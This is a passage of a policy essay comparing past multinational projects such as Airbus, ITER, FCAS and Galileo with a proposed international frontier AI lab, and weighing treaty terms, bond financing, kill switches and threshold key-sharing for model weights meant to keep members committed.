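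French shareholders held 53% of the merged company, so on ownership Grosch was right to say that CII had bought control of Honeywell Bull, although Time described the merger as an American takeover. However, the company's later computers followed Honeywell Bull's designs more than CII's. The French state nationalised the company in 1982, and by the late 1980s Bull was, by its own account, Europe's leading computer manufacturer, with 45,000 employees. France therefore did reasonably well out of leaving for a while, but Bull needed a state rescue a few years later. Siemens stayed in the business and eventually sold Fujitsu's largest computers under its own name, while Philips gave up on large computers.

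This is the closest precedent for the American offer that Leicht fears, but Honeywell was a company looking for a good deal, and there is little sign that Washington was trying to break up Unidata. A joint AI project could lose a member in the same way. If an American lab offered to merge with Mistral and leave French investors with just over half the shares, a French president who already doubted the project might accept.

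### Britain and the atomic bomb

No country left the wartime project to build an atomic bomb, but the United States, its strongest member, stopped sharing with the others. The allies would have to fear the same in a US-led AI project.

Britain was at first ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. A British committee concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and that autumn President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort. Churchill's government responded coolly because it didn't want to give away its lead. By the middle of 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British, and in January 1943 they cut off most of the exchange of information.

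Churchill and Roosevelt restored the exchange in August 1943 with the Quebec Agreement. Neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against a third country or give anyone else information about it. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. In return, Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would get after the war. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both decided to end it.

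These were secret agreements between two leaders, and Congress had approved neither. The American copy of the second went missing after Roosevelt died. In 1946, while a Soviet spy ring in Canada was in the news, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which made it illegal to share information about nuclear weapons with any other country. Its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, reportedly said later that he would have acted differently if he had known what Roosevelt had promised. If the agreements had been a ratified treaty, Congress would at least have known that the act broke a promise.

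Britain still had bargaining power because the two governments had been buying uranium from the Belgian Congo together and the United States needed more of it. In January 1948 Britain let the Americans take all of the Congo's output for two years and gave up its right to be consulted before they used the bomb. In return it got only limited technical information. The Dutch government has had a similar experience with ASML, whose machines are at least as hard to replace as Congolese uranium was.

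Britain decided in 1947 to build an atomic bomb alone. The British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, brought home much of what they had learned, and Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. Full cooperation with the United States resumed only in 1958. By then Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb and needed American help much less than it had in 1946.

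### Airbus without the British government

Britain was a founder of Airbus that left and later came back. In September 1967 it agreed to pay 37.5% of the cost of designing a large airliner, the A300, with France paying the same and West Germany 25%. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025), which promotes the proposal by Tan and colleagues, credits France and Germany with starting Airbus and mistakenly describes Britain as joining later.

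The British government pulled out of the A300 project in April 1969, before anyone had built an aircraft, because it doubted that the A300 would sell. Rolls-Royce, which was supposed to make the engines, had also found a more attractive customer in the American company Lockheed. Within two months, France and West Germany signed a new agreement to split the cost equally, which doubled the German share. They had already redesigned the A300 as a smaller aircraft that could use American engines.

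The wings would have been much harder to replace. Hawker Siddeley, the British company that had done much of the design work, stayed on as a subcontractor. It paid part of the cost itself and borrowed from the West German government. The A300 first flew in 1972 and entered service in 1974.

In 1978 Boeing invited British Aerospace, which by then had absorbed Hawker Siddeley, to build the wings of its new 757. Once again, a European company had a good reason to work with an American one instead of Airbus. This time the British government found a way to work with both. Rolls-Royce made engines for the 757, and British Aerospace became a partner in Airbus in January 1979 with a 20% stake, about half of what Britain had given up ten years earlier. This is a precedent for Leicht's idea that latecomers should get worse terms, and Britain rejoined despite them.

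Airbus survived partly because a company could stay in the project after its government left. AI researchers might also be able to stay, since they can move or work under contract. But a joint AI project would lose the use of a data centre if the host government wanted the chips for itself. France and Germany could also replace Rolls-Royce because an American company was free to sell them engines. A joint AI project couldn't count on Nvidia to replace the chips it lost when a member left.

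### ITER without the United States

The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community began designing the ITER fusion reactor together in 1988. Ten years later they had a detailed design, but no member had offered to host the reactor and pay the largest share of the cost. Congress had been cutting the American fusion budget, and some physicists doubted that the reactor would perform as promised. Congress refused further funding for ITER in 1998, and the United States left the following year.

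The remaining members were the EU, Japan and Russia, which had taken the Soviet Union's place. In 2001 they finished a smaller design that would cost about half as much. The members had asked for a cheaper design while the United States was still taking part, so its exit wasn't the only reason for the change. The United States returned in 2003, and China joined that year. The United States lost very little by leaving, because it saved several years of contributions and came back before construction began.

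After the United States rejoined ITER, Congress again cut funding for the project. The Bush administration asked for $160 million for the 2008 financial year, and Congress provided about $11 million. The United States remained a member but did not pay most of what it had promised.

ITER could survive all this because no rival was about to make it obsolete. It now expects to start research in 2034, nearly half a century after design work began. Its redesign alone took about three years, while Leicht allows the AI project about two years to deploy its first frontier model. A three-year redesign would add $600 billion to the AI project's costs, based on the cost of delay he gave in his 80,000 Hours interview. That is more than the project's original budget.

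### One fighter becomes two

In 1983 Britain, France, Italy, Spain and West Germany began planning a fighter aircraft together. France wanted one light enough to land on an aircraft carrier, with the French company Dassault leading the design. The others preferred a heavier aircraft. In August 1985 Britain, Italy and West Germany decided to go ahead without France, and Spain joined them a few weeks later.

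France was able to leave because Dassault was already building its own experimental fighter, which flew in July 1986 and led to the Rafale. The other four countries built the Eurofighter. Both aircraft entered service in the early 2000s, years later than planned, and both have sold well abroad. Europe wasted money developing two similar fighters, but each side got an aircraft it wanted.

Germany nearly left the Eurofighter too. In 1992, with the Cold War over and reunification to pay for, its defence minister announced that it would pull out. The partners kept Germany in by agreeing to a cheaper version. A coalition could also lower its AI model's specification to keep a member, but Leicht thinks a model well short of the frontier isn't worth having.

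If a coalition split as the fighter project did, its members would also need enough money for two AI models. France and its former partners could each pay for an aircraft. But if Germany and France left a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia, the remaining members would have to raise $500 billion from about two-thirds of the coalition's original GDP, and Germany and France would need another $500 billion for their own project.

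### FCAS: the same dispute forty years later

France and Germany tried again in 2017, when President Macron and Chancellor Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS). It was meant to combine a fighter, drones and a secure network called the combat cloud, and Spain joined later. On 8 June 2026, two German officials said that Macron and Merkel's successor, Friedrich Merz, had agreed to scrap the fighter (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). The whole programme was supposed to cost €100 billion. *Germany Kills €100 Billion FCAS Fighter at ILA Berlin* (Tech Times, 2026) puts spending by June 2026 at €4 billion, with no prototype after nine years.

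Many of the arguments were the same as in 1985. France needed an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier, and Germany needed neither. Dassault and Airbus also disagreed about who was in charge. In 2019 they had agreed that Dassault would lead on the fighter and Airbus on the drones and combat cloud, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*. But once Spain had joined, Airbus represented two of the three countries and wanted a larger say over the fighter, while Dassault wanted full control. Dassault also refused to give Airbus patents and sensitive information, according to German television reports cited in Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie*. Early in 2026 the head of Airbus suggested building two versions of the aircraft, which made the quarrel worse.

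Accounts differ on who left. Rinke describes a joint decision, while UA.News writes that Berlin ended its participation. Dagens PS's *Tyskland och Spanien förhandlar om stridsflyg* says Paris left because of the fight over leadership. The French presidency said the German authorities had concluded that they couldn't put more pressure on the companies. In November the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, denied that governments were responsible at all. He said the founders had paid too much attention to the project's "ideological superstructure" and too little to its organisation and contracts.

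Pistorius has an interest in blaming the companies because his own government took part in the decision. But his criticism of the founders would apply equally to a joint AI project that recruited "value-aligned" governments before settling what Mistral would hand over and who could overrule it.

By the end of November 2026 France was developing its own fighter, while cooperation on the combat cloud continued under the FCAS name. Germany still hadn't chosen a replacement. It could try to join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in which Britain, Italy and Japan plan to have a fighter in service by 2035, or start a new European project with Spain and perhaps the Swedish company Saab. Pistorius wants to decide by the end of March 2027, almost ten months after the break. In *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, Linnemann (2026) expects that an aircraft developed by Germany, possibly with Sweden, wouldn't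 be ready until the early 2040s.

GCAP's members have good reasons to limit Germany's role. Germany would bring money and orders, but the three founders have already divided the work and the intellectual property, as Dagens PS's *Airbus söker stridsflygspartner* explains, and they don't want to miss their 2035 deadline. In November the Financial Times reported that Italy's defence minister wanted to offer Germany only observer status, which would give it no part in the design. The Italian government denied this and said observer status would be a first step towards full membership. Linnemann wonders how believable the denial is. When Merz visited Rome on 30 November, he called GCAP "one of the two alternatives we're considering", according to Yeni Şafak's *Merz says Germany, Italy will discuss sixth-generation fighter jet program* (2026).

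Airbus doesn't want a minor role either. Michael Schöllhorn, who runs its defence business, has said the company won't just make "the fin or a wing". Hawker Siddeley did very well making only wings, but Airbus is much larger and expects to lead. If a German government left a joint AI project and later wanted to join another, it could face the same choice between a junior role and starting again.

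FCAS broke up after spending about 4% of its expected cost, so even after nine years its members had little money at stake to keep them together. If Leicht's project spent its budget evenly, half would be gone in two years, so a similar break-up would be most likely in the first months, while the companies were still arguing over who leads.

### Galileo after Brexit

Britain contributed £1.2 billion, according to its government, to Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. It also built important parts of the system, and a company in Surrey made the navigation payloads for many of the satellites. By the 2016 referendum on EU membership, most of the first generation of satellites was in orbit or under construction, and Galileo began offering its first services that December.

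Britons can still use Galileo's open signal, which is available to anyone with a suitable phone. Galileo also has an encrypted signal for governments and armed forces that is harder to jam or fake. In 2018 the EU said that Britain, as a non-member, could no longer help to design the secure parts of the system, and that British companies couldn't bid for the most sensitive contracts. Britain had helped to write the rules that kept non-members out. The British government could have negotiated for access to the encrypted signal, but it didn't want its armed forces to depend on a system whose security it couldn't inspect.

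The British government got no refund of its contributions to Galileo. It announced that Britain would build its own satellite navigation system, at an expected cost of £3–5 billion, but dropped the plan in 2020 after about two years of studies. British forces continued to use the encrypted signal of the American GPS. The EU moved a Galileo security centre from Britain to Spain, and some companies moved work to the continent, but the programme continued with little interruption.

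Few British voters probably had Galileo in mind when they voted to leave the EU. A joint AI project that belonged to the EU could likewise lose a member through a vote about immigration or budgets. Petropoulos and colleagues' institute would have this weakness if it became an EU partnership.

### Comparing the cases

In the atomic case, the table treats Britain as the member that left, although Congress shut it out.

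| Project | Stage when the member left | Could the others replace it? | What alternative did it have? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unidata: France, 1975 | First computers just launched | They didn't try | A merger with Honeywell Bull | The venture ended within months |
| Atomic bomb: Britain, 1946 | Bomb built and used | Yes, by then | A national programme, after six years | The United States continued alone and resumed full cooperation in 1958 |
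| Airbus: Britain, 1969 | Design | Its money and engines, but not easily its wings | Engine sales to Lockheed | Aircraft in service in 1974, Britain back in 1979 |
| ITER: United States, 1999 | Design | Yes, for a cheaper reactor | Its own fusion research | Smaller design, United States back in 2003 |
| European fighter: France, 1985 | Early planning | Yes | Dassault's own fighter | Two separate aircraft |
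| Galileo: Britain, after 2016 | First services starting | Mostly | American GPS | Project continued, Britain lost access to secure parts |

Five of the six projects survived in some form, but nobody can tell from these six how often a departure ends a project. Historians write more about projects like Airbus than about those that fell apart before they had a name. These six are also well known partly because the country that left was large. Few people outside physics remember that Spain left CERN in 1969 and returned in 1983. Offers that a government quietly refused are even harder to find.

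No one can tell which feature of Unidata caused its collapse. The French had an attractive alternative, they built part of the computer range, and Grosch already considered the venture close to failure. It is also easier to call a member irreplaceable after the project has collapsed. Siemens and Philips might have continued without CII if they had wanted to badly enough, as France and West Germany continued without Britain's money.

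Airbus survived the early exit of a founder that was due to pay over a third of the cost, because West Germany agreed to pay twice its original share. This fits poorly with the simple example of five members sharing a cost, in which one early exit brings down the whole coalition. Two governments could agree on new shares in weeks, but the EU, Canada and Australia would probably take longer because so many parliaments would have to approve them.

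The cases also give little evidence that democracies are the safest partners. Britain, France and the United States were all democracies when they left projects or shut out a partner. The main autocracies involved have a somewhat better record. Spain joined Airbus in 1971 under Franco's dictatorship and stayed, and the Soviet Union and then Russia stayed in ITER when the United States left. This is weak evidence, because hardly any autocracies took part and those that did may have had no better alternative. But democracies with good alternatives have left projects they shared with other democracies.

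### Why AI would be less forgiving

Airbus and ITER both had time to recover, but an AI lab that lost two years might not. Leicht expects the project to learn many of its techniques by hiring people from American labs, but he thinks this could soon stop working as the labs keep more of their work secret from their own staff. If a member's departure delayed hiring by two years, the project might never learn techniques it could have learned at the start.

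A coalition might survive the delay if progress at the frontier slowed or American companies spent less, because it could then have time to redesign its project, as ITER's members did. A departure would also do less harm before the members had built much. France and West Germany lost very little time when Britain left Airbus. The worst case is probably a departure in the second year, when the data centres are running but the project still has no competitive model.

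Leaving an AI project also differs from these earlier exits because a government can take a complete copy of the model weights with it. France couldn't take Unidata's factories in Germany, and Britain can't use Galileo's encrypted signal without keys from the EU. But a member that left with the weights and had enough chips would need nothing more from its partners until a better model came out.

The same copy would greatly help an ally that had been shut out. British scientists came back from Los Alamos with knowledge, but Britain still had to build reactors and produce plutonium before it could test a bomb. If Washington expelled Britain from a joint AI project and Britain had its own copy of the model, it could still use the model the next day. Within a year or two, though, it would have to choose between buying a newer model and paying to develop its own.

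## How could members be bound to see the project through?

Leicht proposes that members commit most of the project's money, staff and infrastructure at the start, so that a government that leaves can't take its contribution with it. The members would own the lab together, and a government that left early would lose its shares.

Losing the shares would matter most to a government that got an American offer while the project was going well. In the example of five members sharing a cost, each became much harder to tempt once half the money had been spent, provided it couldn't get any of that money back, which forfeiture ensures. But a member has no shares to lose at the start, and shares in a lab that looks likely to fail are worth very little, so forfeiture would hardly restrain a government that had lost faith in the project.

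Having members pay most of the $500 billion in advance would help bind them at the start. But that would be at least $250 billion, and few finance ministers would hand over their share to an organisation that had no staff yet. Parliaments would more readily approve a binding promise to pay later.

### Two treaties with strict terms

Eurozone governments made such a promise in the treaty that set up the European Stability Mechanism (2012), a fund that lends to members in financial trouble. They committed "irrevocably and unconditionally" to contribute up to €715 billion, more than Leicht's project would cost. But they have paid in only about €82 billion, and the fund has never had to call in the rest. The founding agreement of the ITER fusion reactor, published by the EU body Fusion for Energy (2006), instead lets members leave on demanding terms.

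| | European Stability Mechanism | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Who may leave? | The treaty has no article on leaving | Any member except the host, after ten years |
| What does a leaver still owe? | Not applicable | Its share of construction, and of dismantling if the reactor is already running |
| Who settles disputes? | The other governments, then the EU's Court of Justice | The members themselves, through talks, mediation or arbitration if they agree to it |
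| Do national export controls apply? | Not to the fund's assets, as far as its work requires | Yes, members needn't transfer anything that their own controls forbid |

The right to withdraw matters less than it seems, because a member can stop paying without leaving. Under ITER's agreement, which took effect in October 2007, the United States couldn't have given notice of withdrawal until 2017. Congress still cut most of the American contribution about two months after the agreement took effect.

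The treaty for the eurozone's rescue fund deals with this better. A member that misses a payment can't vote until it has paid, and the fund asks the others for more in the meantime. The extra payments protect the fund but raise the other members' bills, which can lead them to leave too, so the treaty limits each member's liability to its own share of the capital. Germany's constitutional court demanded assurances about this limit two weeks before the treaty took effect, and the members restated it in a declaration on the day it did, according to the Dutch treaty database at Overheid.nl.

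A frontier project would need a looser limit, because it would spend everything its members had promised, leaving no reserve. A limit of 125% of each member's planned share would be enough to cover even Germany's withdrawal, and parliaments would know before voting the most they might have to pay.

The project could also copy the fund's rule for starting. The treaty took effect only after governments responsible for 90% of the capital had ratified it, so nobody had to pay before the largest members had committed. Under this rule, a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia could still start if either Canada or Australia failed to ratify, but not if both did. The eurozone governments signed the treaty in February 2012 and had it in force by the end of September, though they were in the middle of a financial crisis.

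### Owing the money to investors

The Stability Mechanism borrows from investors, backed by its members' promises. A frontier project could do the same by selling bonds, spending the proceeds on chips and data centres, and repaying investors from members' instalments. Britain, France and other donors have paid for vaccines this way since 2006, through the International Finance Facility for Immunisation.

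Without the bonds, a government that leaves saves whatever it has not yet paid. With them, it owes that money whether it stays or leaves, so leaving is much less attractive. Britain, for example, could no longer save its unpaid share by accepting an American offer. A government could still refuse to pay, but it would then default on investors as well as disappoint its partners, and its own borrowing would probably become more expensive.

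If the project issued $500 billion in bonds at 3% and repaid them in equal parts over ten years, it would pay about $80 billion in interest. Members would also go on paying for years even if the lab closed. But borrowing would let the project buy chips early, before the US government began to take it seriously.

### Sites, switches and divided weights

Rules about money can't stop a host government from keeping the chips on its territory. Leicht would spread the project over several countries, partly so that no one government could take too much of it. The project could also deny every country with a large data centre the right to withdraw, as ITER does with its host, and ban the seizure of its property, as the eurozone treaty does for its fund. These rules would help against a minister who wanted the chips for local companies, but not much against a government willing to send soldiers. They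 might also make countries less eager to host.

Forethought proposes kill switches mainly to restrain the United States. But if the leaders of all nine founders can use them, each founder can also threaten the others. A government that was about to leave or wanted a discount could halt the whole project. It would be safer to let a single founder stop the computers for a few days and require several to agree to a longer shutdown. A switch also can't stop a copy of the weights that somebody has already moved to other chips.

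Forethought's rule that six of the nine founders must agree to unlock the weights would help prevent such copying. Cryptographers call this threshold secret sharing. The weights fill a very large file, so the founders would probably encrypt them with a short key and divide only the key.

Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the best-known method of splitting a key in 1979. Suppose the EU, Canada and Australia want any two of them to be able to unlock a model, and the key is the number 7. They draw a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and has a random slope, say 5. Its height is 12 after one step, 17 after two and 22 after three. The EU gets the 12, Canada the 17 and Australia the 22, and they destroy the drawing. The EU and Canada can together work out that the line rises by 5 at each step, so it must have started at 7. Canada can't work out the key alone, because a line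 from any starting height could pass through its one point.

To require six of nine shares to recover the key, the founders would use a polynomial of degree five, a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems also do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that even five shares together reveal nothing about the key.

Forethought's design favours the allies more than Forethought points out. The United States would need five of its eight allies to unlock the weights, but any six allies could unlock them without it. If each founder kept a copy of the encrypted weights, the allies could keep using the latest model after an American exit, on the half of the chips that would be outside the United States. But if four founders left and took their shares of the key, the other five would be locked out. The remaining founders should therefore choose a new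 key after each exit, while they still have enough shares to do so.

This protection mostly ends when somebody runs the model, because chips can't yet compute with encrypted weights at a useful speed. A host government that seized the building while the model was running might get a working copy. Some newer chips keep data encrypted until it reaches the processor, which should stop a dishonest technician but perhaps not a state. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines defeated several such protections on server processors, using home-made equipment that cost under $1,000.

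The members could instead run half of the model's layers in one country and half in another, so that neither host had all the weights. A signal takes roughly 80 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic and return, so a model split between Europe and Canada could produce at most about 12 words or word fragments a second for each user. A model split between two neighbouring countries could run much faster. Splitting the model would reduce the risk of theft but increase the risk of shutdown, because either host could stop the model by turning off its half.

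### Answering a chip embargo

Under Leicht's coercion shield, members would answer a chip embargo by withholding supplies that the American chip industry needs, so every government that controlled one of those supplies would have to take part. If the Netherlands alone refused, the shield would lose ASML's lithography machines. Several companies make memory, so if only some of them stopped deliveries, the others would gain customers, and each government would be tempted to let its partners make the sacrifice.

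The EU might be able to overrule the Dutch government on exports. Since December 2023, its Anti-Coercion Instrument has let it restrict exports when another country uses trade to force a change of policy, and the Council can decide by qualified majority that this is happening. A US embargo meant to stop the project would probably count as coercion, although the US government would say it was protecting national security. But the procedure can take many months, and the instrument doesn't bind Japan or South Korea.

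Withholding the machines would also hurt the coalition. ASML, whose total sales were about €28 billion in 2024, sells its most advanced machines mainly to TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel, of which only Intel is American. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, so cutting it off would in time reduce the supply of chips the project wanted to buy. Leicht adds that the members would use up leverage that could otherwise get them access to American models or help them play the United States and China against each other.

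Washington could also retaliate. ASML makes the light sources for its extreme-ultraviolet machines in San Diego, so the US government could stop it from building new machines for any customer. European chip designers depend on American software, and many European companies and ministries depend on American cloud services. The United States could restrict any of these without involving tariffs or defence.

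Leicht calls the shield "a highly risky bet". It depends on Americans feeling so far ahead that they would rather tolerate a project they dismiss than endanger their own supply chain. But he also expects Washington to reconsider selling chips once the project starts to succeed. The shield would then be weakest when the members had the most to lose. Chips already delivered to the project would be a better defence.

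### Which commitments outlast a government?

Leicht wants national envoys, or "project czars", who hold ministerial or state secretary rank, believe in the project and know how to get things done in their own capitals. They would warn the lab when it was about to cross a political line, and warn their governments when they were getting in the lab's way. This should prevent some quarrels, but a new prime minister could replace her country's envoy on her first day. If she opposed the project, a senior politician known for believing in it would be the first person she removed. Choosing envoys together with the opposition, for a fixed term, would make them somewhat harder to remove.

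A funding commitment is more durable if a law provides for the payments without a yearly vote. Many parliaments vote on spending every year, so a government can stop paying for something by leaving it out of the budget. Ireland's payments to the European Stability Mechanism don't need a new vote each year, because an act of July 2012 provides for them to come from the Central Fund (Irish Statute Book, 2012). A later government that wanted to stop them would have to change the law.

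Italy shows that such a commitment can survive a hostile government. Giorgia Meloni's party had long criticised the Stability Mechanism, and in December 2023, while she was prime minister, Italy's lower house rejected a reform of it. Italy still stayed in the fund and kept its €125 billion pledge. But leaving the fund would have raised doubts about whether Italy would keep the euro, and leaving an AI lab would have no such consequence.

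A Joint Undertaking under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which Petropoulos and colleagues recommend, would also survive national elections fairly well. The EU sets its long-term budget for seven years, and a new French government couldn't withdraw France's share on its own. A Joint Undertaking can also start quickly. EuroHPC, which buys and runs European supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed, though it had only 36 staff in 2023.

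Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that their institute would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, and the EU budget could plausibly cover much of that. Leicht's project is too big for that budget, because the EU's $416 billion share would be nearly a fifth of the almost €2 trillion that the Commission has proposed for 2028–2034. Members might also dispute whether Article 187 could support military work, since it concerns research, technological development and demonstration. Canada's payments would still depend on a separate agreement, which a Canadian government could end.

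Tiered membership might help after an election if members could move down as well as up. A government that had promised voters to cut spending on AI could become a partial member and still pay something. It would have to remain responsible for payments it had already promised, because otherwise members could move down to avoid them.

### Strict terms can discourage joining

Rules that make leaving harder also give governments a reason not to join. Helfer (2005) argues in *Exiting Treaties* that governments sign more readily if they know they can withdraw, but that the same right lets them leave when the terms no longer suit them. They can also threaten to leave to get their way, as the United States did with UNESCO and the International Labour Organization.

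The right to leave could make a country more willing to join. Suppose Germany would pay $100 billion in two equal instalments, thinks the project has a 60% chance of success, and would know by the halfway point if it was going to fail. If Germany could leave then, its expected payment would be $80 billion, so it would join if success was worth more than $133 billion to it. Without that right, it would pay the full $100 billion, and success would have to be worth more than $167 billion.

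But Germany's partners would have the same right to leave. If some of them used it and the chance of success fell below about 43%, Germany would be better off if no member, including Germany, could leave. Strict terms are therefore worth accepting only if members expect them to stop many others from leaving.

Treaties differ in whether they include an exit clause. In 2010 Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau reported that 60% of a random sample of 142 international agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Without such a clause, international law generally allows a party to leave only with the others' consent, unless the parties evidently meant to allow withdrawal. In 1997 North Korea tried to withdraw from a UN human rights treaty that had no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General rejected the withdrawal, and three years later North Korea submitted an overdue report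 under the treaty.

A report costs much less than $100 billion. A government that can't leave openly may also leave in practice by paying late or sending weaker staff. Helfer points out that announcing a withdrawal at least opens a state to scrutiny. Other countries may also punish a state for withdrawing, but only mildly. Schmidt, who studied treaties registered with the UN, finds that after a withdrawal the other members ratify 7.9% fewer agreements with the departing state over seven years. That probably wouldn't deter a finance minister hoping to save tens of billions of dollars.

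ITER's members partly avoided the dilemma by making withdrawal easy at first and harder later. While they waited to ratify the agreement, they applied it provisionally, and any of them could withdraw on 120 days' notice, according to the text on Lexaris. The ten-year bar on withdrawal began only after that. A frontier project could likewise let governments leave easily while its engineers chose sites and tested whether they could work together, then bind the governments before it ordered most of the chips.

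The agreement could also let members close the project jointly without letting any of them leave individually. ITER's members can end their agreement early only if all of them agree, which would be too strict for a lab that might fall hopelessly behind. A frontier project could hold a review after two years and close if a supermajority thought it had failed, returning any unspent money. Closing at that point would spare Germany most of the second payment in the calculation above, and the supermajority rule would prevent Washington from ending the project by winning over one government. Koremenos found in 2005 that about two-thirds of the treaties in a similar sample had a fixed duration, so parliaments are used to fixed-term commitments.

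### Terms for each kind of project

Leicht's coalition most needs rules about money, because it would have to spend so much before it had anything to sell. Its best option is probably a separate treaty modeled on the European Stability Mechanism, with bonds, a high threshold for starting and a joint review after two years. Canada and Australia would be unlikely to accept the EU's court, so the members would need an arbitration panel. The threat of forfeiting their shares would bind members a little more. The shield is too uncertain for them to plan around.

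In a project led by the United States, the same financial rules would protect the allies much less, because the United States could pay for everything itself. Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, but past presidents have taken the United States out of treaties without asking Congress. The allies would get more protection from keys divided among the members, their own data centres and a right to unlock the latest model if the United States left. They should also refuse a clause like ITER's on export controls, since it could allow an order like the one against Fable in June without any breach of the treaty.

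A research institute like the one Petropoulos and colleagues propose could bind its members less strictly, because it could lose a partner and continue with fewer programmes. They cite the example of CERN, where they say members commit to at least seven years of funding and may then withdraw. The small company that Tan and colleagues want to start with hardly needs a treaty. It could begin with a contract between the laboratories, and the governments could agree on stricter terms if they later decided to build something much more expensive.
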